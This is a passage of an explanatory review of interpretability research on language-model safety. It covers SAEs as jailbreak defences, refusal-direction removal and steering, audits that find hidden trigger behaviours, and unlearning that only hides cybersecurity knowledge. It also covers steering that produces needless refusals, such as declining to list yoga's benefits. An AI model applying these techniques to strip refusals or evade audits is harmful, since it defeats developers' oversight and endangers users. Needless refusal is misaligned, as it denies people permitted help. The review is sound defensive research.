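Researchers can't directly count the features in a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a substitute measure. They took versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained against alterations of different sizes, and trained SAEs on their activations at four depths. With the same number of dictionary entries in use, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately. Reconstruction is harder when more features overlap, so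 Gorton and Lewis took the lower error as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other explanation.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) are less convinced, because nobody has ruled out other causes of the lower error. For instance, adversarial training might make activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlapped.

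A second measurement by Gorton and Lewis fits the interference argument better. In the last stage of ResNet18, unaltered pictures activated 126 SAE entries on average, and pictures altered by a strong attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if the attack worked by slightly disturbing many features. However, pictures altered by a weaker attack activated only 128, and an SAE trained on ordinary pictures may need extra entries to represent any sufficiently unusual activation.

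The main contrary evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from each SAE entry's share p of the total activation, with the formula

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as four features. If one entry has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the four count as about 1.2 features. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with it.

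Adversarial training often increased the number of features, though it should always reduce it if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. In small networks that sorted pictures into two classes, the number rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60 percent. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deep layers rose to as much as four times its original value. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to remove some.

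They acknowledge that the count depends on the quality of the SAE and can change with its settings, so it is safer for comparing networks than as an absolute count. The two ResNet18 results can both be true, because they come from different image datasets and proxy measures, and a network could use more features while becoming easier to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions contribute to vulnerability in controlled examples, but they leave open how common this is in deep networks.

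Stevinson and colleagues came closest to changing superposition itself in a realistic classifier. They trained vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, to recognise ten classes, and inserted a narrow layer just before the final decision. When this layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted well which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, enough for every class to have its own, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks evidently exploited the heavy overlap in the two-dimensional layer.

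The attacks did not depend on this crowding, though. Accuracy under attack was 11.5 percent with the narrowest layer and 13.8 percent with the widest, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 57.6 to 89.1 percent. Of the pictures that the classifier originally got right, the share it still got right under attack fell from about 20 percent to 15.5. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that lost capacity is not what makes the networks vulnerable. The result also weakens the hope that cleaner structure will protect a model, because relieving the crowding in this layer changed how attacks worked without making them much less successful. Earlier layers may still have been crowded. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that vulnerability requires it. Attackers exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest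 alteration, so removing one weakness can leave others.

### Random noise

The most encouraging results for unmixed features concern noise. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared networks whose neurons each respond to several unrelated things with monosemantic versions, whose neurons each respond to one. They froze a network that had learned from unlabelled pictures and trained a simple classifier on top of it. With correct labels, the mixed and monosemantic versions were about equally accurate on a set of 100 classes, at 66.8 and 66.7 percent. When 90 percent of the training labels were wrong, the mixed version scored 34.4 percent and the monosemantic one 48.1 percent. Converting the mixed network's output with an SAE, instead of training the network differently, gave 45.9 percent. Monosemantic versions also did better with random noise in the pictures.

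None of this involved an adversary. In the invented network with 20 overlapping features, random changes produced an error of about 0.09 and aligned changes of the same size produced 0.4, so a network could tolerate random changes and still fail on aligned ones. The property Zhang and colleagues studied is also different from overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions are perpendicular, because those directions do not line up with the neurons.

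In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Further training on a harmless task can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and they tried to prevent this by forcing the changes to be sparse. On a text classification task, ordinary further training raised the average score for harmful answers from 4.83 to 7.90, while the sparse method lowered it to 3.53. On a set of general instructions, the two methods scored almost the same, at 6.12 and 6.04. It is hard to generalize from such different results, and the researchers measured how sparse the changes were, not whether the model's features became cleaner.

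### From classifiers to chat models

In a toy model, researchers can raise or lower superposition by changing the sparsity of the inputs. Nobody has an equivalent control for a whole real network. Gorton and Lewis changed ResNet18's robustness through adversarial training and measured a proxy for superposition, so the training might have changed both without either causing the other. Bereska and colleagues propose using an architecture that discourages superposition and then measuring robustness. This test would need to hold the network's size and data constant, because both also affect robustness.

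It would still be a test of small numerical changes. A chatbot user cannot change thousands of features by 0.002 each. They choose words, and each word changes many features at once by amounts that the model determines. They can also make large changes, because a jailbreak does not have to closely resemble an innocent message. A classifier's robustness is defined for changes up to a certain size, and that limit has no obvious counterpart in conversation.

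Jailbreaking a chat model also differs from fooling a classifier, because a classifier that mistakes a truck for a car has misread the image, while a chat model usually has to understand a dangerous request to fulfil it. Interference could still play a part if odd wording activated features that overlap with the refusal direction and lowered the activation along that direction below the level at which the model refuses. Reducing superposition would then make jailbreaks harder. But a jailbreak might instead supply a believable excuse, and a model that has learned to accept such excuses would do so however little its features overlapped. Toy models and image classifiers can't show which of these is more common. Researchers have begun to test jailbreaks more directly by inserting SAEs into language models.

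Less superposition may also make a model less capable. Gorton and Lewis note that superposition lets a network simulate a much larger one, and that a network loses this advantage if it gives up superposition for robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that mixed features made a toy model with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions classify more accurately, as long as there was no noise. But Bereska and colleagues' wide networks became robust without giving up features, so a developer may be able to make a model robust by making it larger instead of less capable.

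Any protection from reducing overlap between features applies to attacks through the input. Someone with the weights can change the activations directly, and less overlap might even make that easier. In the earlier example of a clinic's model, steering one feature also raised the reading for another that overlapped with it. Such side effects make tampering less precise, so a developer who removed the overlap from an open-weight model could make it harder to fool with prompts but also make its refusals easier to remove without affecting other behavior.

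## Sparse features placed inside language models

Anyone with a language model's weights can insert an SAE partway through the model and pass on only what its dictionary can express, so the later layers receive a signal built from a small number of features. If mixed features make jailbreaks easier, the altered model should be harder to jailbreak.

### Routing activations through an SAE

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into six open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. At one middle layer of each model, they replaced every activation h with ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of h from its few active features, without retraining the model.

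Their two main attacks add text to a harmful request, and both assume full access to the model, including the SAE when it has one. One uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output, and the other searches without them. Across the six models, the gradient attack had a median ASR of 55.0 percent when designed for and tested on the plain model, and 19.05 percent when designed for and tested on the version with the SAE. The corresponding medians for the other attack were 19.35 and 9.7 percent.

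The table shows the gradient attack's results for each model, as percentages of about 218 harmful requests. The medians calculated from these rows, 53.2% and 20.0%, differ slightly from the published ones.

| Model | Plain: request alone | Plain: attack designed for it | With SAE: request alone | With SAE: attack designed for the plain model | With SAE: attack designed for the SAE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
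| Gemma 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

On the Gemma and Mistral models, attackers who took the SAE into account did better than attackers who reused the old text. On Gemma 9B, their success rate was about four times as high. They did worse on the two Llama models, which suggests that their search missed attacks that would have worked. Because a real attacker would use whatever worked best, the relevant figure for each model is the highest of its three SAE results. The median of these is 25.0 percent, compared with 53.2 percent for the plain models. By this measure, the SAE roughly halved the success rate of the gradient attack, a large reduction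 but smaller than the headline figures imply.

The results for the other attack are weak evidence. On average, the plain models complied with 30.9 percent of the harmful requests without an attack and only 20.4 percent under this one, so the attack reduced compliance. A defence that makes such an attack less successful may not do much against an effective one.

Attackers might also do better with more time. Saiyed and colleagues tripled the length of the gradient attack's search on two models. Attacks designed for the SAE version of Llama 8B then succeeded on the plain model 64 percent of the time, up from 24 percent. The improvement against the SAE version itself would be more informative, but the paper does not report it.

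### Attackers who can only send prompts

Two other tests are more relevant to users of closed models. In the first, Saiyed and colleagues sent the models 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts and had three automatic judges score the answers. One judge's average ASR fell from 23.2 to 16.0 percent with the SAE. Another's fell from 44.8 to 41.4 percent, which is within the margin of error. The third looked for refusal phrases, and by its count the models failed to refuse about 96 percent of the time without the SAE and 97 percent with it. The SAE evidently did not make the models refuse more often. If their answers became less harmful, that may be because they became less competent.

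The second test measured how often attacks prepared on one model succeeded on another. With the gradient attack, the median success rate was 8.75 percent between plain models and 2.65 percent between models that both had SAEs. However, someone attacking a closed model with a hidden SAE would probably prepare the attack on an ordinary open model, and the median from plain models to SAE versions was 7.5 percent, only slightly below 8.75. The attack without gradients showed a larger drop in the same comparison, from 15.25 to 8.2 percent. The comparisons don't cover exactly the same pairs of models, but based on the gradient result, the developer of a closed model has little reason to expect much protection from a hidden SAE.

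### Features or compression?

An SAE expresses an activation in sparse features, which people may be able to name, and discards whatever those features cannot express. Saiyed and colleagues attribute the protection to a "representational bottleneck", but they did not test a bottleneck without interpretable features, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of legible features from that of losing information.

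Their most striking result has the same problem. On Gemma 9B, they took attacks designed for the plain model, which succeeded there 77.3 percent of the time, and tried them on versions with sparser and sparser SAEs:

| Features active at a time | Success of attacks designed for the plain model |
|---|---|
| 310 | 21.2% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 11 | 0.9% |

An SAE with 11 active features usually loses more of the activation than one with 310, so compression could equally explain this result. Most of the fall in attack success had also already happened at 310 features. On Llama 8B, the success rate also fell, from 2.3 percent to 0.5 percent, but with about 218 requests that is a drop from five successes to one. These are all transferred attacks, designed without the SAE in mind, and text tuned to one model's exact activations might stop working after almost any disturbance.

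Some of the paper's other evidence favours the simpler explanation. It cites an earlier defence that adds random noise to the model's representation of the input. This noise contains no readable features, but it reduced the ASR of the same gradient attack on another model from 94 percent to zero. The position of the SAE also matters. In Qwen2.5-7B, transferred attacks succeeded 58.8 percent of the time without an SAE, never with one at layer 7, and 59.6 percent of the time with one at layer 23. A person can read features at layer 23 too, so readable features alone do not protect a model. The difference between layers may be because an error introduced early has more layers in which to disrupt what follows.

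Saiyed and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the features. They listed each text's most active SAE features and, for pairs of texts, measured what share of all the features listed appeared on both lists. The share averaged 0.36 for two attack texts and 0.09 for an attack text and a random one, which they interpret as evidence that attacks exploit a shared set of features. But two random texts averaged 0.33, so attack texts resembled one another hardly more than random texts did. Their analysis of the search is more convincing. With the SAE in place, the gradients changed less from step to step and the search ended further from its goal. The model may have had fewer weaknesses, or they may only have been harder for this kind of search to find.

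A proper control would replace the SAE with a step that loses as much information but has no nameable features, such as ordinary compression or random error of the same size. The experiment would also need to measure performance on ordinary tasks, since a model that writes nonsense would also have a low ASR. Saiyed and colleagues describe a trade-off between defence and utility, but they report no test of ordinary tasks. Their closest measurement is how often harmful requests succeed without an attack, so the defence's effect on everyday use is unknown.

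### Choosing which features to strengthen

Another approach changes only selected features of the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt by O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who found SAE features that were active when a model refused unsafe prompts and strengthened them while the model ran. The model refused more, but stronger steering substantially lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

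Assogba and colleagues choose features differently. They take a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak, and read the SAE features over the same words in both. For each feature they average the strength over those words and subtract the jailbreak figure from the plain one. They did this for 2,020 pairs, made with five kinds of jailbreak. Features that differed in more than 95 percent of pairs were probably responding to formatting, so they discarded these. They then kept the features that shifted consistently in one direction and ranked them by

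|median shift| / (standard deviation of the shift).

A feature that typically shifts by 2 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 2, and ranks above one that typically shifts by 5 with a standard deviation of 10, which scores 0.5. To steer the model, they add each chosen feature's average shift back to the activation:

h → h + α(Δ₁φ₁ + Δ₂φ₂ + … + Δₙφₙ),

where Δ is a feature's average shift, φ is its direction and α sets the strength. They also restore whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so this method involves no compression. The sum in brackets is a fixed vector that a developer can calculate in advance. The SAE helps to choose the vector and has no further work to do while the model runs.

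The next table compares this method with ordinary steering, which uses the average difference between whole activations, and with two defences that need no access to activations. One reminds the model in the prompt to behave responsibly, and the other screens prompts with a commercial filter. The scores are 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers to twelve kinds of jailbreak. For both kinds of steering, they come from the safest setting that lowered results by no more than 10 points on any of three tests of ordinary performance.

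| Model | No defence | SAE steering | Ordinary steering | Reminder | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

SAE steering did clearly better than ordinary steering on two models and slightly better on the others. It lowered scores by about 7 to 9 points on a test of following instructions, but by less than 3 on MMLU, so it largely avoided the damage that O'Brien and colleagues had found. The reminder lowered scores by almost nothing and did better than SAE steering on Llama. The filter did better than SAE steering on every model, although the comparison does not count the harmless messages the filter would block.

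With no limit on side effects, stronger steering raised all four models' safety scores to about 99, but their fluency fell from nearly 100 to below 20. This is why it matters so much that the SAE bottleneck was not tested for ordinary performance.

Assogba and colleagues also tried an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's answers. It reduced the undefended models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. SAE steering raised them to between 25 and 36 within the 10-point limit, while ordinary steering reached at most 24 and a filter on the models' answers reached 36 to 43. With a 25-point limit, SAE steering scored 63 to 68 on three models and 34 on Gemma 9B, well ahead of ordinary steering. The attack responds to the defended model, but its designer did not tailor it to this defence. SAE steering also does not protect open weights, since anyone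 who runs their own copy can leave out the added vector.

### Sparse but hard to name

These experiments are better evidence than the bottleneck experiment that sparse features themselves can help a defender. When Assogba and colleagues applied their word-matching step to SAE features, steering improved safety with no loss of information, but it didn't improve safety when they applied the step to ordinary activations. They also compared 13 SAEs of different sparsity on Gemma models and found no consistent link between sparsity and the balance of safety and performance. In the bottleneck experiment, however, the results on Gemma 9B were strongly linked to sparsity, plausibly because sparsity determined how much information the SAE discarded.

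The features may not need to be legible. The selection method does not use their descriptions, and Assogba and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts failed partly because researchers relied on them and chose only a handful of features. Effective steering often required tens or hundreds of features. On Llama, the top feature responds to text about legal limits on free speech, which seems relevant, but others have labels about musicians, healthy drinks and permissions in cloud computing. A developer can locate and measure these features without being able to say what they represent.

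All of the top 25 features on Llama were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak, and only six were active at all. The free-speech feature's average activation fell from 11.9 to 2.7. Assogba and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often suppress features of the original request instead of introducing new ones. If so, a jailbreak monitor may need to detect missing features.

Prompt length could also explain this result. Most of the highest-ranked features had nearly the same average strength in plain requests, about 11, although their labels have nothing in common. They may all respond to something in short prompts that disappears in longer ones, such as the way the model represents the opening words. Comparing short harmless requests with the same requests inside long harmless prompts would help test this explanation.

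*Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li and colleagues, 2025), cited by Saiyed and colleagues, also showed that small changes to an input can manipulate SAE features. This is a greater problem for a monitor, which relies on the SAE reading, than for a fixed steering vector, which the developer adds regardless of the reading.

Attackers can use the same dictionaries. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* that someone with full access to a small open model could make its answers more harmful by strengthening small groups of SAE features.

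### Neurons as ready-made tools

Training an SAE takes a lot of computing, whereas every model already has neurons. Shone and Dunlap used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the texts that activate them and what they add to the model's output. This required no further training or labelled examples. Trained classifiers were usually better detectors, so a company with plenty of labelled data gains little from using neurons for detection. But the neurons roughly matched trained methods at steering, which makes a model easier to control for anyone who has its weights.

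Neurons were more useful for finding out how further training had changed a model. A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a blind test on 58 sets of changes to models with hidden behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word that the model hinted at but never admitted. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, audited each set three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40 percent of audits when it could see only outputs, and in 61 percent when it could also push the model further in the direction of its training changes. Adding neuron readings raised this to 75 percent.

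One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the test prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in its answers, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. This gives defenders with access to the weights an advantage. However, the answers were known in advance, and the model that did the audits also graded them. Most of the test cases came from public collections, so their makers were probably not trying to hide anything from someone reading the neurons.

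In the study's other case, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods hid the knowledge instead of removing it. The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and 新智元 reports that some of the models scored close to 25 percent, about what guessing would produce. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

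The neurons helped explain how the methods hid the knowledge. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, had in effect installed a trigger that made text about cybersecurity disrupt the model's calculations. Others let the model compute the answer, then suppressed it just before the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the correct answers rank first again.

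An attacker with the weights could use this knowledge, but may not need it. 新智元 also cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, in which further training on some of the supposedly forgotten facts restored accuracy on other, unrelated facts to 88 percent of its original level. Attackers could therefore already undo unlearning without reading the model's internals. Developers gained an explanation of why a safeguard that passed its test did not work, and they can use it before they release a model's weights.

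Knowledge can be hard to delete even when its location is known. In the companion study, removing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 新智元. Neurons also serve more than one fact. Shone and Dunlap found one in Llama 8B that contributes the name "John" to the model's recall of both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Switching off that neuron to remove the first fact would risk weakening the second.

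## Experiments that remove or add the refusal direction

Refusal is much simpler to remove from a model than a single fact, which can take hundreds of neurons. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that they could remove to turn refusal off or add to turn it on.

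### One direction in 13 models

The researchers found the direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful requests with its activations on harmless ones. They then tested whether removing the direction stops the model from refusing, and whether adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise fulfil.

To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers subtracted from every activation its component along the direction, much as subtracting 2v brought the score to zero in the clinic example. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Without the direction, they largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. The answers had to be checked too, because a model that produced nonsense would also have stopped refusing. To test whether the direction was sufficient, the researchers added it while the models answered 100 harmless requests,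 and the models began to refuse those too. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body.

Arditi and colleagues describe this as closer to a proof that such a direction exists than a careful study of how best to find it. They compared many candidates and kept the one that worked best for both suppressing and inducing refusal on a separate set of requests. They also don't know what the direction represents. It might be "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name. Strictly speaking, the direction is only partly legible, because people can locate, measure and remove it but can't confidently name it.

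In some models, something other than the refusal direction could evidently still cause refusals. With the direction removed, three Llama 2 models fulfilled only 4 to 23 percent of another set of harmful requests when given their developer's default system prompt, and 61 to 80 percent without it. Three Qwen models fulfilled 75 to 84 percent with or without theirs. In practice, a system prompt offers little protection against someone running their own copy of a model, who can change the prompt.

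Removing the refusal direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which a model might well refuse to discuss.

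They also tested one string of text that jailbroke one small model when added to harmful requests. The string lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. So at least one attack through the input had much the same internal effect as removing the direction.

### Several directions instead of one

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal, instead of deriving one from average activations, and found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction you can make by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. If the basic directions are b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) is in the cone because it equals 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂, but (0.6, −0.8) is outside because it would need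 a negative amount of b₂. All the models they tested had refusal cones, with up to five dimensions. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as dimensions were added.

The basic directions of a cone are perpendicular, but removing one can still affect another. Within one layer, changing an activation along v does not affect its component along the perpendicular direction, as in the clinic example. Later layers, however, process the changed activation nonlinearly. Wollschläger and colleagues took two perpendicular refusal directions and found that removing either one weakened the other later in the model.

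They therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, in which removing one leaves the model's expression of the others almost unchanged at every layer. They found several. Removing any one of them weakened refusal more than removing a random direction did, but directions found later in the search had less effect. In one small model, Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together weakened refusal more than removing the standard direction did. This suggests that the directions belong to different mechanisms, although the researchers trained all of them towards the same target answers and can't rule out that they missed others.

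A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond what the model can do, such as describing its childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derived separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for vague or impossible requests.

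These directions still have much in common. Joad and colleagues used SAEs to break them down and found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a long tail of features specific to particular subjects or styles. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 70 to 87 percent of refusals, depending on the model. Most directions derived from a single kind ended far fewer, and in Gemma none ended more than 14 percent.

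The results for the safety direction are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues report that removing it made safety refusals collapse, but in the combined test on Gemma, removing it ended only 1.8 percent of refusals. Six of the 11 kinds of refusal were safety refusals, so the figure should be much higher unless the combined test contained few of them. The evidence for a shared core is stronger than the evidence about what each direction does on its own.

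### Why more directions need not mean more safety

A safeguard with several parts may be more or less robust than one with a single part. In a hypothetical model, four components each add 0.5 to a refusal score, for a total of 2. If the model refuses only when the score is above 1.6, an attacker can stop refusal by removing any one component, which lowers the score to 1.5. If the threshold is 0.4, the attacker has to remove all four, because one remaining component is enough to trigger refusal.

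Real models seem to fall between these cases. In Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments, removing one independent direction weakened refusal, and removing more weakened it further. The models evidently had some redundancy, but it gave them limited protection. In Joad and colleagues' study, removing just the mixed direction was also enough to end most refusals of 11 kinds.

Redundancy works best against an attacker who knows about only some of the components. An attacker with the weights can keep searching for the others, test the result and remove several at once. Training that builds redundant refusal would have to make this search difficult, and adding a few more directions might not be enough.

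Having several independent refusal directions may matter more to a user who can only send prompts, because the prompt would have to suppress them together. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that inputs can suppress at least one of these directions, but they did not show how much harder it is to suppress all of them.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it represents the instruction as harmful. Some needless refusals may occur when a model represents an instruction as harmless but refuses it anyway.

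*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar separation in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Researchers asked the models to classify a request instead of fulfilling it. Steering a model away from compliance made it refuse the task, while lowering its perception of harm made it classify the request as safe. If the compliance and harm directions were only different estimates of the same thing, both changes should have affected the answer in the same way.

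Because of this separation, a defender can still read a model's internal representation of harm after its refusal has been removed. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of whether an instruction is harmful. They used this representation to build a detector that performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to screen text, though such a detector protects people only where someone runs it.

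A model can also represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, even when no one has tampered with the model. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three open models in 18 languages and found cases where this happened because the activation did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

Refusal seems to depend on the harm signal in some cases but not others. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that raising perceived harmfulness could lead to refusals, so the signal can affect refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) identifies a direction specific to harmful combinations of pictures and text in models that take both, but the models still gave safe responses after this direction was completely removed. Some other methods of removal sharply lowered refusal but also made the answers less coherent. At least in these models, the representation most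 useful for monitoring is not the one an attacker would need to delete.

### Reasoning models and agents

The original experiments used chat models that had to decide whether to refuse before writing their first word. A reasoning model has more time to change course. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models and found that the chain of thought influences whether a model refuses. Holding one chain of thought fixed made the decision much more consistent across attempts. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the chain of thought also disrupts simple steering of refusal. Refusal may therefore also form during the reasoning, though attackers can try to influence the reasoning too.

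The evidence on agents, which are models that act through software tools, is conflicting. Siu and colleagues reported in December 2026 that removing the refusal direction from agents cut their refusal rates from 29–85 percent to 0–3 percent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) calls the direction only a "partial mediator" of whether a model acts. Across the five model families in that study, removing the direction raised the rate of tool calls in some families and lowered it in others, by roughly 5 to 22 points. After the removal, 64 to 78 percent of the calls were unsafe, compared with 61 to 89 percent before. An agent that no longer refuses in words does not necessarily carry out the harmful action, and a model may refuse a request in conversation but carry it out when it has tools. In four of the five models, access to tools alone lowered the activation along the refusal direction.

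Refusal may also depend on the character a model is playing. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places the persona before the refusal direction in the causal chain, so that changing the persona can weaken refusal before the refusal direction has any effect. A developer who monitored or protected only that direction would leave the persona unprotected.

### Adding the direction as a defence

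The yoga example suggests that a legible refusal direction helps attackers more than developers. Removing the direction gives an attacker roughly what they want, which is a model that refuses nothing. A developer wants the model to refuse some requests and answer others, and adding the same vector to every activation does nothing to distinguish between them.

Joad and colleagues tested this with 200 requests, half of which the model should refuse and half of which it should answer. They chose the requests so that, before steering, the model was right about exactly half of each group. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more of both groups, usually nearly all of them, but overall accuracy stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 percent. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. A direction derived from incomplete requests made the model express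 confusion, while one derived from requests for professional advice produced disclaimers. In ordinary use, where most requests are harmless, a model that refuses almost everything would be far less than 50 percent accurate.

*Behavior Beyond Text* found the same problem in agents. Stronger steering towards refusal reduced unsafe actions almost to zero, but it also reduced legitimate tool use.

Better directions help developers somewhat. Adding the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found led to more refusals of harmful requests than adding the standard direction did, at any given rate of needless refusals. Removing them also did about 40 percent less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average. The added precision therefore helped both attackers and defenders, but the attacker's task was easier to begin with. To do much better, a developer probably has to apply steering selectively, for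 instance only when the harmfulness signal is high.

### Random and unrelated vectors

Steering can also weaken refusal without being aimed at it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions and tested them on 100 harmful requests. No model complied with any request without steering, but random steering raised the rate of harmful compliance to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the request. In the main comparison, a randomly chosen vector and a randomly chosen request produced a harmful answer 4.6 percent of the time in Llama 8B and 3.8 percent of the time in Qwen 7B. Llama's MMLU score fell by less than 1 percent at this steering strength, so the model had not broken down.

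Accidental overlap with the refusal direction probably doesn't explain the effect. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with any given direction. Llama 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical similarity is 1/64, or about 0.016. The vectors that Korznikov and colleagues added were three quarters as long as an average activation, so they typically shifted the activation along the refusal direction by only about 1 percent of its length. The rest of the disturbance must have interfered with refusal in some other way. Steering did the most harm in the early and middle layers, and the researchers suspect that it disrupts how the model arrives at a refusal.

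SAE features with harmless meanings had similar effects. Of 1,000 features tested in Llama, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests, and the most effective ones concerned things like modal verbs and brand identity. These features had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. Even the most effective feature worked on only 35 requests, and a feature's success on one type of harmful request poorly predicted its success on others, so a developer could not easily screen out the dangerous features by testing each on a few prompts.

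Some of the weakness therefore does not depend on whether refusal is legible. A model whose refusal direction nobody could find would still sometimes comply when someone disturbed its activations. Knowing the direction still makes a big difference, because removing it largely eliminates refusal, whereas a random vector fails about 95 percent of the time. The gap is smaller for a persistent attacker. Korznikov and colleagues found that someone who could steer a model and see its answers, but not read its activations, could on average quadruple the success rate of random steering.

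Steering for ordinary purposes can weaken refusal too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4 to 42 percent. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data, intended to make a model more compliant or better at formatting its output, substantially increased the success of jailbreaks by users who could only send prompts. A developer who used such a vector on a public chatbot would weaken its safeguard for every user, and attackers could exploit this without knowing anything about the model's internals.

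Steering sometimes has the side effect of making a model harder to attack. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined steering that developers apply during training to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. Steering to prevent hallucination (making things up) lowered the ASR by 39 to 85 points in all three models. Steering to prevent sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) changed the ASR only slightly, and whether it rose or fell depended on the model and the test. General performance changed little in both cases, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the effect on safety.

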